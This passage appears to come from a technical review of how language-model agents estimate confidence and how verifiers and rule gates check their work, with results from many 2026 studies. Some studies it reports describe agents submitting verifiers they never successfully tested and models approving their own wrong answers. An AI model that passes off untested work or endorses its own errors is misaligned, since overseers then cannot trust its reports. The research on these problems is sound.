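Mei and colleagues then tried having a model criticise the first round of reasoning before it stated a confidence. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also cite earlier work in which asking for step-by-step reasoning improved calibration, but that work tested models that weren't specially trained to reason.

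Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that reasoning beyond some point makes a model overconfident. Their explanation is that the first few tokens commit the model to a hypothesis, and that later tokens, which depend on the earlier ones, mostly add support for it. Confidence therefore grows even if the hypothesis is wrong. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 47 trick questions. One asks how long a frog takes to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 each night. (The answer is 8 days, because on the eighth day it reaches the top before it can slip.)

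| Amount of reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Light | 73% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 65% | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Heavy | 74% | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The reported expected calibration errors (ECEs) can't be right. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, so it can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Without reasoning, that overall gap was 0.49, but the reported ECE was 0.04. The claim that calibration was worst with light reasoning depends on these figures.

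The overall gaps are more believable and suggest that reasoning helped. Mean confidence was between 95% and 99% at every level, while accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, so the gap halved. But this evidence is weak because the test used few questions, and only 42% of all the responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence. If the model tended to leave out its confidence when it was unsure, the usable responses would be the more confident ones. Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a rule that stops reasoning when stated confidence exceeds an independent estimate of accuracy by too much, but they did not test it.

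These results are easier to reconcile if stated confidence starts high and reasoning seldom lowers it. Reasoning would then narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy when it corrects enough answers, but the model would be no less confident in the answers it still gets wrong.

### What rescaling changes

If a model is consistently overconfident, developers can correct its numbers afterwards. Temperature scaling does this with one parameter, $T$, which they choose to fit a set of examples with known outcomes. For a single confidence $c$, the new value is

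$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

With $T = 1$ nothing changes, and a larger $T$ pulls every value towards 50%.

In the earlier example of 20 answers, the model gave the first ten 90% confidence and the other ten 60%. With $T = 2$, the 90% becomes 75% and the 60% becomes 55%, so ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05. But the first ten answers still rank above the other ten, so the AUROC remains 0.60.

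Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 50% to the other, which makes it unsuitable for a model that says 73% and succeeds 35% of the time. Platt scaling adds a second parameter that shifts all the scores up or down:

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right).$$

As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the scores stays the same.

Rescaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so it can't improve a gate whose threshold already comes from data. In the example, a gate set at 75% on the new scale fires on the same answers as one set at 90% on the old scale. Rescaling helps when people choose the threshold by reading the score as a probability, or when they compare scores from different models. Even then, good calibration alone doesn't keep false triggers below a chosen rate.

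Zhao's arithmetic experiment shows how much ECE can depend on the scale of the confidence scores alone. Four ways of converting the same token probabilities into scores ranked the problems identically, but their ECEs at the first step ranged from 0.133 to 0.265.

In the coding study, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's standard reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt that asked for bugs. Kaddour and colleagues do not say whether they tested the scaling on tasks that they had not used to fit it, so 0.01 may be optimistic. Even after scaling, the ranking was still close to chance. When a score separates good work from bad this poorly, a fitted scale will put most estimates near the overall success rate, here 35%. Such estimates can be well calibrated, but they give a gate very little basis for telling good work from bad.

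The bug-finding prompt did no better at ranking GPT-5.2-Codex's solutions. It lowered the estimates by 11 points on solutions that worked and 12 points on solutions that failed, much as rescaling would. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

The prompt seemed to make the other two models' estimates more informative. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's estimates by 5 points on working solutions and 18 on failed ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 8 and 16 points. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude, but neither improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

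In one of the study's examples, a solution was meant to add a missing field to a library catalogue's search results. The standard reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and put the chance that it was correct at 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still drop the field from the output, and put the chance at 25%. The solution failed, and no rescaling of the first estimate could have singled it out, because the standard reviewer had not looked at the function that dropped the field.

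### Calibrators fitted to whole trajectories

A calibrator can change the ranking if it uses more than one score. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* computes 48 features from the token probabilities of a finished trajectory. Some describe how confidence changes from one step to the next, some describe how much it varies within a step, and some cover the first and last steps. The rest record properties such as the number and length of steps. The calibrator multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability with the function $\sigma$ above.

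This simple model has few parameters, so it needs little data. With 100 to 400 labelled trajectories on short factual questions, it had lower and steadier error than neural networks trained for the same purpose. A second version, which drops features that contribute little, usually did better than the full one.

| Method | Factual questions: ECE / AUROC | Graduate science: ECE / AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam: ECE / AUROC |
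|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Token probabilities of the last step | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| Trajectory calibrator, reduced version | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

On the science questions, temperature scaling removed two-thirds of the calibration error and left the ranking almost unchanged, while the trajectory calibrator improved both. On Humanity's Last Exam, where success is rare, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.436, possibly because it can't move scores below 50%. The calibrator almost eliminated the error there, but its AUROC was only slightly higher than stated confidence's. Some of the calibrator's ranking ability may also come from task difficulty, since Hathidara found that step number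 and output length alone can predict failure well.

A calibrator can lose its calibration on a new kind of task even if it still ranks answers equally well. One trained on multiple-choice exam questions and then applied to Humanity's Last Exam had an AUROC of 0.645, about the same as one trained on Humanity's Last Exam (0.644), but its ECE was 0.504 instead of the latter's 0.031. A gate using the transferred calibrator could keep the same signal but would need a new threshold. Moving from factual questions to graduate science also made the ranking worse, with AUROC falling from 0.706 to 0.629. Transfer between two similar sets of factual questions caused no loss.

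*Agentic Confidence Calibration* also trained a general calibrator on seven sets of questions and applied it to GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tool use. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself, which the paper presents as its main success. AUROC is more relevant for a gate, and on that measure the general calibrator did worse, with 0.647 against 0.686. All of these calibrators used complete trajectories, so the results apply to accepting or rejecting finished work, not to stopping an agent part-way.

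### Training a model to state its confidence accurately

Training can change the confidence estimate itself. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, it does not reward the model for stating its confidence accurately.

The remedy is to add a penalty based on a proper scoring rule, which is a rule whose expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score is such a rule. Suppose that an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $c$. With probability $p$ the penalty is $(1-c)^2$, and otherwise it is $c^2$. The expected penalty is

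$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The model can't change the last term by stating a different confidence. The first term is never negative and is zero only when $c = p$, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model states the true probability. If $p$ is 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30.

The penalty must square the difference between confidence and outcome. If it used the absolute difference, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% confidence but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would reward overconfidence.

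A model could also lower the penalty by giving plainly wrong answers and stating 0% confidence. To prevent this, RLCR gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. With the best possible $c$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model still earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in a different form, with a reward of $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. On factual reasoning questions, training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score improved from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 35.8% every time would have scored 0.230, so the trained confidence must also separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

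They also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning when it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer and the model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $3.5p$ with the marker and $7p - 2$ without it. The model therefore does better to write the marker when $p$ is below a threshold of 4/7, or about 57%. A developer who wants a different threshold would have to change the rewards and train again.

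Guo and colleagues combined the marker with a probe on the model's hidden states to decide when to look up more information. The combination flagged 88% of wrong answers, and 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong. But the model answered only about 29% of questions correctly across the paper's six datasets, so flagging every answer would have been right about 71% of the time.

### Why trained confidences still bunch together

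A model trained with a Brier penalty often keeps using a few high confidence values, though in theory it should learn to use the whole range from 0% to 100%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before this training. Training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

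They trace the problem to how reinforcement learning explores. The model learns only from confidence values that it actually states. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that it states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so, and $J$ its average reward over all values. Training changes $\eta_i$, the model's internal score for that value, in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

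If 30% would be the right confidence but the model outputs it only once in a thousand responses, the push towards 30% is multiplied by 0.001. The model can lower its average penalty more easily by shifting between the high values it already uses.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, the correct ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target value. It learns to state its confidence from all of these responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

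Adding this stage improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With RLCR, average ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On other kinds of questions, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning also improved calibration on those other questions, but it lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

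*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with having a model write its confidence as a number. The model has to sample one of a few familiar numbers, and training can't directly calculate how a small change in the model would change the number it wrote. The paper's method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the high token divided by the combined probability of the two. It can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly to reduce the squared error.

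A simpler change needs no further training. It replaces the confidence score the model wrote with an average of the scores it could have written, weighted by their probabilities. In one test, on a Qwen3-8B model trained only to give right answers, this raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86 but barely changed ECE, which went from 0.199 to 0.192. A developer with access to token probabilities can therefore get a better ranking of an existing model's answers, but still has to recalibrate the scores.

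When confidence scores bunch together, a developer has fewer choices for where to set the threshold. Fan and colleagues counted the usable thresholds for each method and measured accuracy when the system kept only the most confident 50% or 80% of answers. DCPO, one of the methods they compared, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately.

| Method | Thresholds, mathematics | Accuracy on top 50% / 80% | Thresholds, code | Accuracy on top 50% / 80% |
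|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 15 | 95.2% / 91.0% | 12 | 80.9% / 60.8% |
| DCPO | 22 | 95.8% / 94.1% | 10 | 86.3% / 67.9% |
| CREDO | 372 | 98.6% / 96.2% | 932 | 88.5% / 68.6% |

On code, DCPO gave half of all answers the same top confidence, so no threshold could select the best quarter. CREDO made that selection possible, but its accuracy on the top 80% of code answers was statistically tied with DCPO's. The gain was clearer in mathematics, where 1.4% of the most confident half of answers were wrong with CREDO, compared with 4.2% with DCPO. Part of that difference comes from better answers, because CREDO also uses the gap between confidence and outcome to decide which responses the model should learn most from.

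## Using a separate verifier: strict judges, lenient judges and programmed checks

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but the model is still judging its own work. A gate can instead use the verdict of a separate verifier.

### Four kinds of verifier

A process reward model gives each reasoning step a numerical score. Developers train it on steps labelled right or wrong, and the gate triggers when a score falls below a cut-off. They can set the cut-off by hand or with a statistical test. Training takes a lot of labelled data, and the resulting model is soon outdated. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that the Qwen-Math reward models needed 860,000 training examples, and that newer general-purpose models already outperform the 72-billion-parameter version.

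A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its check. It receives the problem and a solution with numbered steps, comments on each step, and then names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. Any capable model can do this from a prompt, without special training.

In self-checking, the model that produced the work also judges it, usually in a new conversation. This is the easiest arrangement to set up, but whatever led the model to make a mistake may also lead it to approve the mistake.

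A programmed check is ordinary code that tests a rule, such as whether an airline's policy allows a booking to be cancelled. Afoud and Wu (2026) point out in *VReAct* that such a check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result on the same input, but misses any error its rule does not describe. They propose running programmed checks first and having a model judge only the work that passes. In their pilot of 47 runs of a small model on five questions, programmed checks produced eight of the nine corrections.

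### Strictness as a trade-off

A strict verifier misses fewer errors than a lenient one but makes more false triggers. Zhou and colleagues measured this tradeoff on two sets of mathematical solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. One, ProcessBench, ranges from school arithmetic to olympiad problems, and the other, Hard2Verify, uses recent problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

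The table shows results on Hard2Verify for a general model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, and a trained verifier, FARE-20B.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | First error located in flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic prompt | 94.0% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, stricter prompt | 78.6% | 18.0% |
| The same, majority vote of eight checks | 92.1% | 18.8% |
| The same, single check with selective steering | 76.2% | 21.5% |
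| FARE-20B | 76.2% | 28.5% |
| FARE-20B with selective steering | 81.0% | 37.3% |

The last column counts a flawed solution as a failure even when the verifier rejects it but identifies the wrong step as faulty. The column therefore overstates how many errors a gate would miss if it only discarded rejected solutions. A gate that goes back to the faulty step needs the right location.

The stricter prompt made Qwen3-8B locate about 5 more errors in every 100 flawed solutions, but also reject about 15 more of every 100 correct ones. If rejecting a correct solution does as much harm as locating an error does good, the stricter prompt is worth using only when at least three-quarters of the solutions are flawed. A majority vote over eight checks removed most of the extra false rejections but located hardly any more errors.

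Steering can make a verifier stricter or more lenient without changing the prompt. Zhou and colleagues had a verifier check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions that it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step. They recorded the verifier's hidden state at the blank line just before its comment on the faulty step. To get a "stricter" direction, they subtracted the average state before a wrong acceptance from the average state before a right rejection. They built a "more lenient" direction in the same way from correct solutions.

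On the ProcessBench subset tested, adding the stricter direction at every blank line made Qwen3-8B pass up to a third fewer flawed solutions as fully correct. The lenient direction reduced wrongly rejected solutions by up to 56.5%. Reducing either kind of error made the other more common. The experiment also suggests that the model already leans towards a verdict before it writes the comment meant to justify it.

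The selective version in the table first uses a small trained classifier to estimate whether the whole solution is correct, then steers the verifier to be stricter on solutions that look suspicious and more lenient on those that look sound. With FARE-20B, this improved both columns. A uniform change in strictness would not do so, because it doesn't use the classifier's information about which solutions deserve more suspicion.

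### A verifier that has just made a repair

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) found that a verifier's verdicts change when it has already checked and repaired other work in the same conversation. A developer who chooses a verifier's strictness by testing it on single solutions may therefore get a different strictness in a long conversation.

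They gave three open models correct ProcessBench solutions to check, so every reported error was a false trigger. In one condition, the conversation already contained an episode in which the model had checked a different solution and responded to a request to repair it. In the comparison condition, it contained an exchange of the same length on a task unrelated to checking. The request to check the new solution had exactly the same text in both conditions.

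The checking episode lowered false triggers in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. An episode containing a real error and its repair lowered them by a further 4 to 6 points, rather than raising them, on the one model where the experiment could test this cleanly.

The models mostly became more reluctant to report errors. The study found no improvement in telling correct solutions from flawed ones, though its test for this was only half as sensitive. Compared with runs that had no earlier conversation, false triggers fell by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points on the three models, and the share of flawed solutions detected fell by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points.

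This exchange helped because the verifiers had started out too strict. The strictest rejected 69% of correct solutions. Mazaheri and Mazaheri read 50 of its false triggers and judged 41 plainly mistaken and 8 defensible but stricter readings. The two models they retested with reasoning switched on started with false-trigger rates of only about 6%. They still became more lenient, but overall accuracy did not improve.

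The effect may not occur in every model. Two other models had failed an earlier screening test because their verdicts hardly responded to changes in the prompt, and one of them became slightly stricter after a repair. The experiment also used only one earlier episode, so it does not show whether leniency builds up over many rounds. Developers can avoid the problem by starting each check in a new conversation, or they can test the verifier with the kind of history it will have in use.

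### Where false rejections come from

Gupta and Joshi describe an extremely strict verifier in their 2026 synthesis of 58 studies. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses were artificially corrupted versions, so they may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

Whether a verifier more often rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones depends on what it checks. On the MATH-500 problems, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Such checkers often reject a right answer because its format is unexpected. A language model judging answers to the same problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Surface features of a response can also mislead verifiers.

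False rejections can be concentrated on the hardest problems. One verifier in the synthesis, which worked without a reference answer, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A gate using it would throw away about half of the correct solutions to problems that the model seldom solves.

Agents can also write their own verifiers. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks, and asked for a program that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The tasks involved calling tools, changing an application's state, or editing code. The researchers then ran each program on hidden solutions, including valid alternatives and deliberate attempts to cheat.

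Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6-astra's programs had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones.

Most of the false rejections behind these averages came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, rather than from all programs being somewhat too strict. In detailed records for nine models, such programs produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. In a separate test of GPT-6-astra, about a third of its programs rejected everything. Adjusting a threshold can't fix these programs. They also inflate the average rejection rate for invalid solutions, because they reject all of them.

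In one task, a customer wanted to close a credit card. The verifier's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so it rejected all nine valid solutions, each of which used that query. The agent that wrote the verifier had tested it with a solution that did not include the query. Even that test failed because the agent had used up its budget for running code, but it submitted the verifier anyway.

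Yin and colleagues found that 16 verifiers were faulty because they required something the task did not. In eight cases, the agent had tested its verifier only on solutions that met the unnecessary requirement. In the other eight, the agent never saw a correct solution pass. Running one complete, known correct solution would expose a verifier that rejects everything. Finding narrower mistakes requires correct solutions that do the task in different ways.

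### When a model checks its own answer

Self-checking tends to fail in the opposite direction. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged whether its own answer was correct, in a new conversation that included the image, the question and its answer but not the reference answer.

On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers, and the paper's averages imply that they rejected about 16% of their right ones. After statistical adjustment, the estimated odds of a mistaken verdict were 56.2 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Odds are the probability of a mistaken verdict divided by the probability of a correct one, so they can differ much more than the error rates themselves. Comparing 71% with 16% without adjustment gives an odds ratio of about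 13.

The models answered about 41% of questions correctly. They accepted about 84% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones, so about 45% of the accepted answers would be right, which is only slightly better than the 41% without any check.

Jin and colleagues also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had produced them. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than the others', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient the judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the first answer did not solve the problem, because models that answered the question again without seeing it repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases.

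Using the verdicts as feedback also lowered accuracy, from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds of checking and revising. In another procedure, the model identifies a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, examines the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and then decides which answer the observation supports. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to about 40%. Accuracy after five rounds was 41.3%, so the procedure prevented the decline but brought almost no improvement.

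The models were small, and in the samples compared they accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. Self-checking may work better with larger models or on other kinds of images. It is still worth testing a self-checking gate separately on wrong answers, because a high acceptance rate on right answers can hide a tendency to accept wrong ones.

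Using a different model as the judge does not fully solve the problem. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, models were overconfident about each other's solutions as well as their own. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading judge models overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

New evidence can help a verifier, but only with the errors that evidence reveals. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) built an agent for desktop computer tasks and had a fresh session of the same type inspect its work before it could finish. The checker saw the task and the saved files, but not the agent's account of what it had done. In one task, it found that only 8 of 14 events were in the calendar and sent the agent back to work.

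On 108 long tasks, eight of the checker's nine final rejections were correct, but it passed 68 of the 76 flawed results it examined. It could spot a missing or unsaved file, but when the agent had misread the source and entered a wrong value, the checker usually misread the source in the same way. Only 29% of the results it passed were fully correct, compared with 28% of all the results it examined. The check still seems to have helped by prompting repairs, since the agent fully solved 29 tasks with it and 25 without it.

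### A verifier with four verdicts

A verifier that can only accept or reject doesn't identify where an error began. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for competition mathematics in which the verdict also determines how far back the system goes. One language model fills three roles: a reasoner that solves the problem, a verifier that checks each step, and a supervisor that keeps a record of every failed attempt. An ordinary program passes work between them and carries out the verdicts.

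The reasoner first explores the problem and stops if it finds a solution that the verifier accepts. Otherwise it writes a plan, usually of 6 to 10 steps, and reports on one step at a time. The verifier checks whether the report achieves the step's goal and whether its argument is correct. The first check catches valid proofs of the wrong thing, such as a proof of only one direction of a two-way claim.

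The verifier then chooses one of four verdicts:

- **Accept:** the reasoner moves on to the next step.
- **Challenge:** the reasoner must defend or revise the step, for at most five rounds.
- **Trace back:** the error began in an earlier step, so the system archives the work from that step onwards and restarts there, keeping any results it has verified.
- **Propose a new plan:** no version of the current step could save the plan. The supervisor decides whether to replace it, and can list approaches that the next plan must avoid.

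One problem asked for the largest constant in an inequality about shapes made of squares. The reasoner found a family of shapes that suggested 3/4 and tried to prove that bound. The verifier challenged the fourth step, and the reasoner ran out of time on it three times. Each time, the system backtracked within the same plan. The supervisor then concluded from the repeated failures that the bound was false, not just hard to prove, and ordered a new plan that did not assume 3/4. The reasoner found a denser pattern and reached the correct answer, 1/2. The underlying model, GPT-5.5, had solved the problem in only one of eight attempts on its own.

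To measure what trace-backs and new plans contribute, Wu and colleagues removed both from a version built on the older GPT-5.2 and turned verdicts that called for either into challenges. The table shows average scores over four attempts. Apex 2025 is a collection of unusually hard contest problems.

| | Apex 2025 | Putnam 2025 | IMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 13.5% | 76.0% | 58.3% |
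| Full system | 52.1% | 91.7% | 75.0% |
| Without trace-backs or new plans | 16.7% | 37.5% | 17.9% |

On the two proof contests, the reduced system did much worse than the model alone, likely because the verifier could keep rejecting a step while the reasoner had no way to change the earlier work that caused the problem. The contests contain only 6 to 12 problems each, but the differences are large and suggest that adding a verifier without a suitable way to recover can be worse than adding none.

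With GPT-5.5, the full system improved the Apex score from 80.2% to 93.8% and took an average of 87 minutes per problem. It traced back at least once in 36% of those runs and changed its plan in 18%. On the easier AIME contests, it never traced back and almost always finished during the exploration stage.

### Rules that block an action

Some errors break a rule that a program can check exactly. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies a simulated airline agent that has to follow a written policy. The agent's tools do not enforce the policy, so a request to cancel a non-refundable booking succeeds and returns no error. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the observed failures left the database incorrect without any error message.

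They added four gates between the agent and the database. Each gate compares a proposed tool call with the current records before any change is made. One blocks cancellations that the policy forbids, one checks baggage changes, one prevents changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before altering it. If a gate blocks a call, the records stay the same, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

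A correctly written rule blocks the forbidden change every time, regardless of the model's own assessment, unless the gate's own code crashes. In this design, the system then lets the call through. The gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks, and a repeat with three times as many trials produced almost the same gain. The share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

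A gate can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared blocked calls with the correct solutions and found that all 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were justified, but only 2 of 42 by the baggage gate. In a test of these four gates and one other, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. In a retail simulation where the tools already enforced the rules, a set of gates did not help, and a programming mistake made it block some corrected requests.

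The cancellation gate was most useful in task 48, where the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gated agent succeeded in all 16 attempts, while ungated versions succeeded at most once in 16. Reminding the model of the policy would probably not have helped, because the user had misled it about the facts. The gate checked the booking record rather than relying on what the user said.

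In task 39, the agent repeatedly triggered a gate instead of finding a permitted course of action, and it failed all five attempts. The gate only blocks a particular forbidden change, so completing the task still depends on what the agent does after the rejection.

Afoud and Wu address such loops by limiting the number of rejections. Once the agent reaches the limit, it stops and names the check it could not pass. In their pilot, ten runs without verification all ended at a step or token limit with no answer. With verification and no separate planning stage, the agent answered in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The versions with verification also had other controls on the agent's loop, so we can't tell from the pilot how much of the difference came from the checks.

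## Halting traces when token confidence drops

Unlike a verifier model or program, which has to examine the work, a gate on token confidence uses only numbers that the reasoning model already produces, so it can run at every token and halt a trace mid-sentence. The main example is DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues built for cases where a model answers the same question many times and a vote decides the final answer.

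### How DeepConf decides

DeepConf uses token confidence, which measures how peaked the next-token distribution is. Fu and colleagues compute it from the 20 most likely tokens at each position and average it over a window of the latest 2,048 tokens, which moves forward one token at a time. The lowest window average is the score of the whole trace. They chose the minimum because they believe that one bad stretch can ruin a solution.

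For each new question, the system goes through five stages:

1. **Warm-up:** the model writes 16 complete traces, and the system scores each by its lowest window.
2. **Threshold:** the system sets a threshold that only the best-scoring 10% of the warm-up traces would pass. A cautious version lets 90% pass.
3. **Halting:** the model writes more traces. If the latest window of a trace falls below the threshold, the system halts that trace, and it gets no vote.
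4. **Weighted vote:** each surviving trace votes for its answer, with its confidence score as the weight of the vote.
5. **Consensus:** the system stops sampling when one answer holds at least 95% of the total weight, or when it reaches its budget, for example 512 traces.

A tenth of 16 is 1.6, so the threshold is close to the second-highest warm-up score. Suppose the two highest scores are 16.4 and 15.9, and the threshold is 15.9. The gate would halt a new trace at the first window that averages 15.8, even if the whole trace would have averaged 17. If new traces resemble the warm-up traces, each has a 2 in 17 chance of beating the second-highest of the 16 scores, so the gate halts about 88% of them.

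The threshold comes from warm-up traces on the same question, so it is relative to the model's confidence on that question. The gate therefore halts nearly nine in ten traces both on an easy question that the model always gets right and on a hard one that it always gets wrong.

### Why a vote can survive so many false triggers

Most of the traces that DeepConf discards can be correct. On AIME 2025, an American high-school contest with 30 problems, a single trace from GPT-OSS-120B is right 91.8% of the time. If a filter discards 90% of the traces, at least about 91% of the discarded traces are correct, even if they include every wrong one. On HMMT 2025, a harder university-run contest, a single trace from the weaker DeepSeek-8B is right 58.1% of the time, so at least 53% of the traces discarded at the same rate are correct.

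A vote over many traces tolerates false triggers because only the most common answer among the remaining traces has to be right. Suppose 60% of 512 traces reach the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 15%. If a gate halted 90% of the traces at random, about 51 would remain, with about 31 votes for the right answer and at most about 8 for any other. The vote would almost certainly produce the same answer. A gate that halts wrong traces only slightly more often than right ones can therefore improve the vote, even though most of the traces it halts are right.

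Parallel traces also usually reach the same answer. *DeepPrune* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 traces per problem from each of four reasoning models and compared them in pairs. On average, more than 80% of the pairs had the same final answer, and for one model 94.5% did. Losing one of these matching traces therefore removes a vote that many others duplicate.

If a system relies on a single trace and the gate halts it when it is correct, no other trace can supply the answer, so the model has to start again. At DeepConf's stricter threshold, it would need eight or nine attempts on average to finish a trace. A gate on a single trace therefore needs far fewer false triggers, or a milder action such as repairing the doubtful passage.

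If the most confident traces share the same wrong answer, the filter keeps them and discards the correct majority, so voting can't correct the error. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses in their results to cases like this.

### Results on finished traces

Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf in an offline and an online form. In the offline form, every trace runs to the end, and the system then keeps the most confident ones for the vote. This can improve accuracy but saves no tokens. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 complete traces per problem, drew 512 at random for each run, and averaged the results over 64 runs.

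The table compares a plain vote of all 512 traces with votes of only the top 10%. One filter ranks traces by their lowest-confidence window, and the other by average confidence over the last 2,048 tokens. BRUMO is a contest run by Brown University.

| Offline, 512 traces | Plain vote | Top 10% by lowest window | Top 10% by last 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
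| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BRUMO 2025 | 86.7% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Average of 23 combinations of model and question set | 83.0% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

The best-known result, 99.9% against 97.0%, is a difference of slightly less than one problem in 30. It is the highest of the 25 combinations of score and filter that Fu and colleagues report for that model and contest. Halting traces early could not have produced it, because it depends on the confidence of each trace's last 2,048 tokens, which is unknown until the trace has finished.

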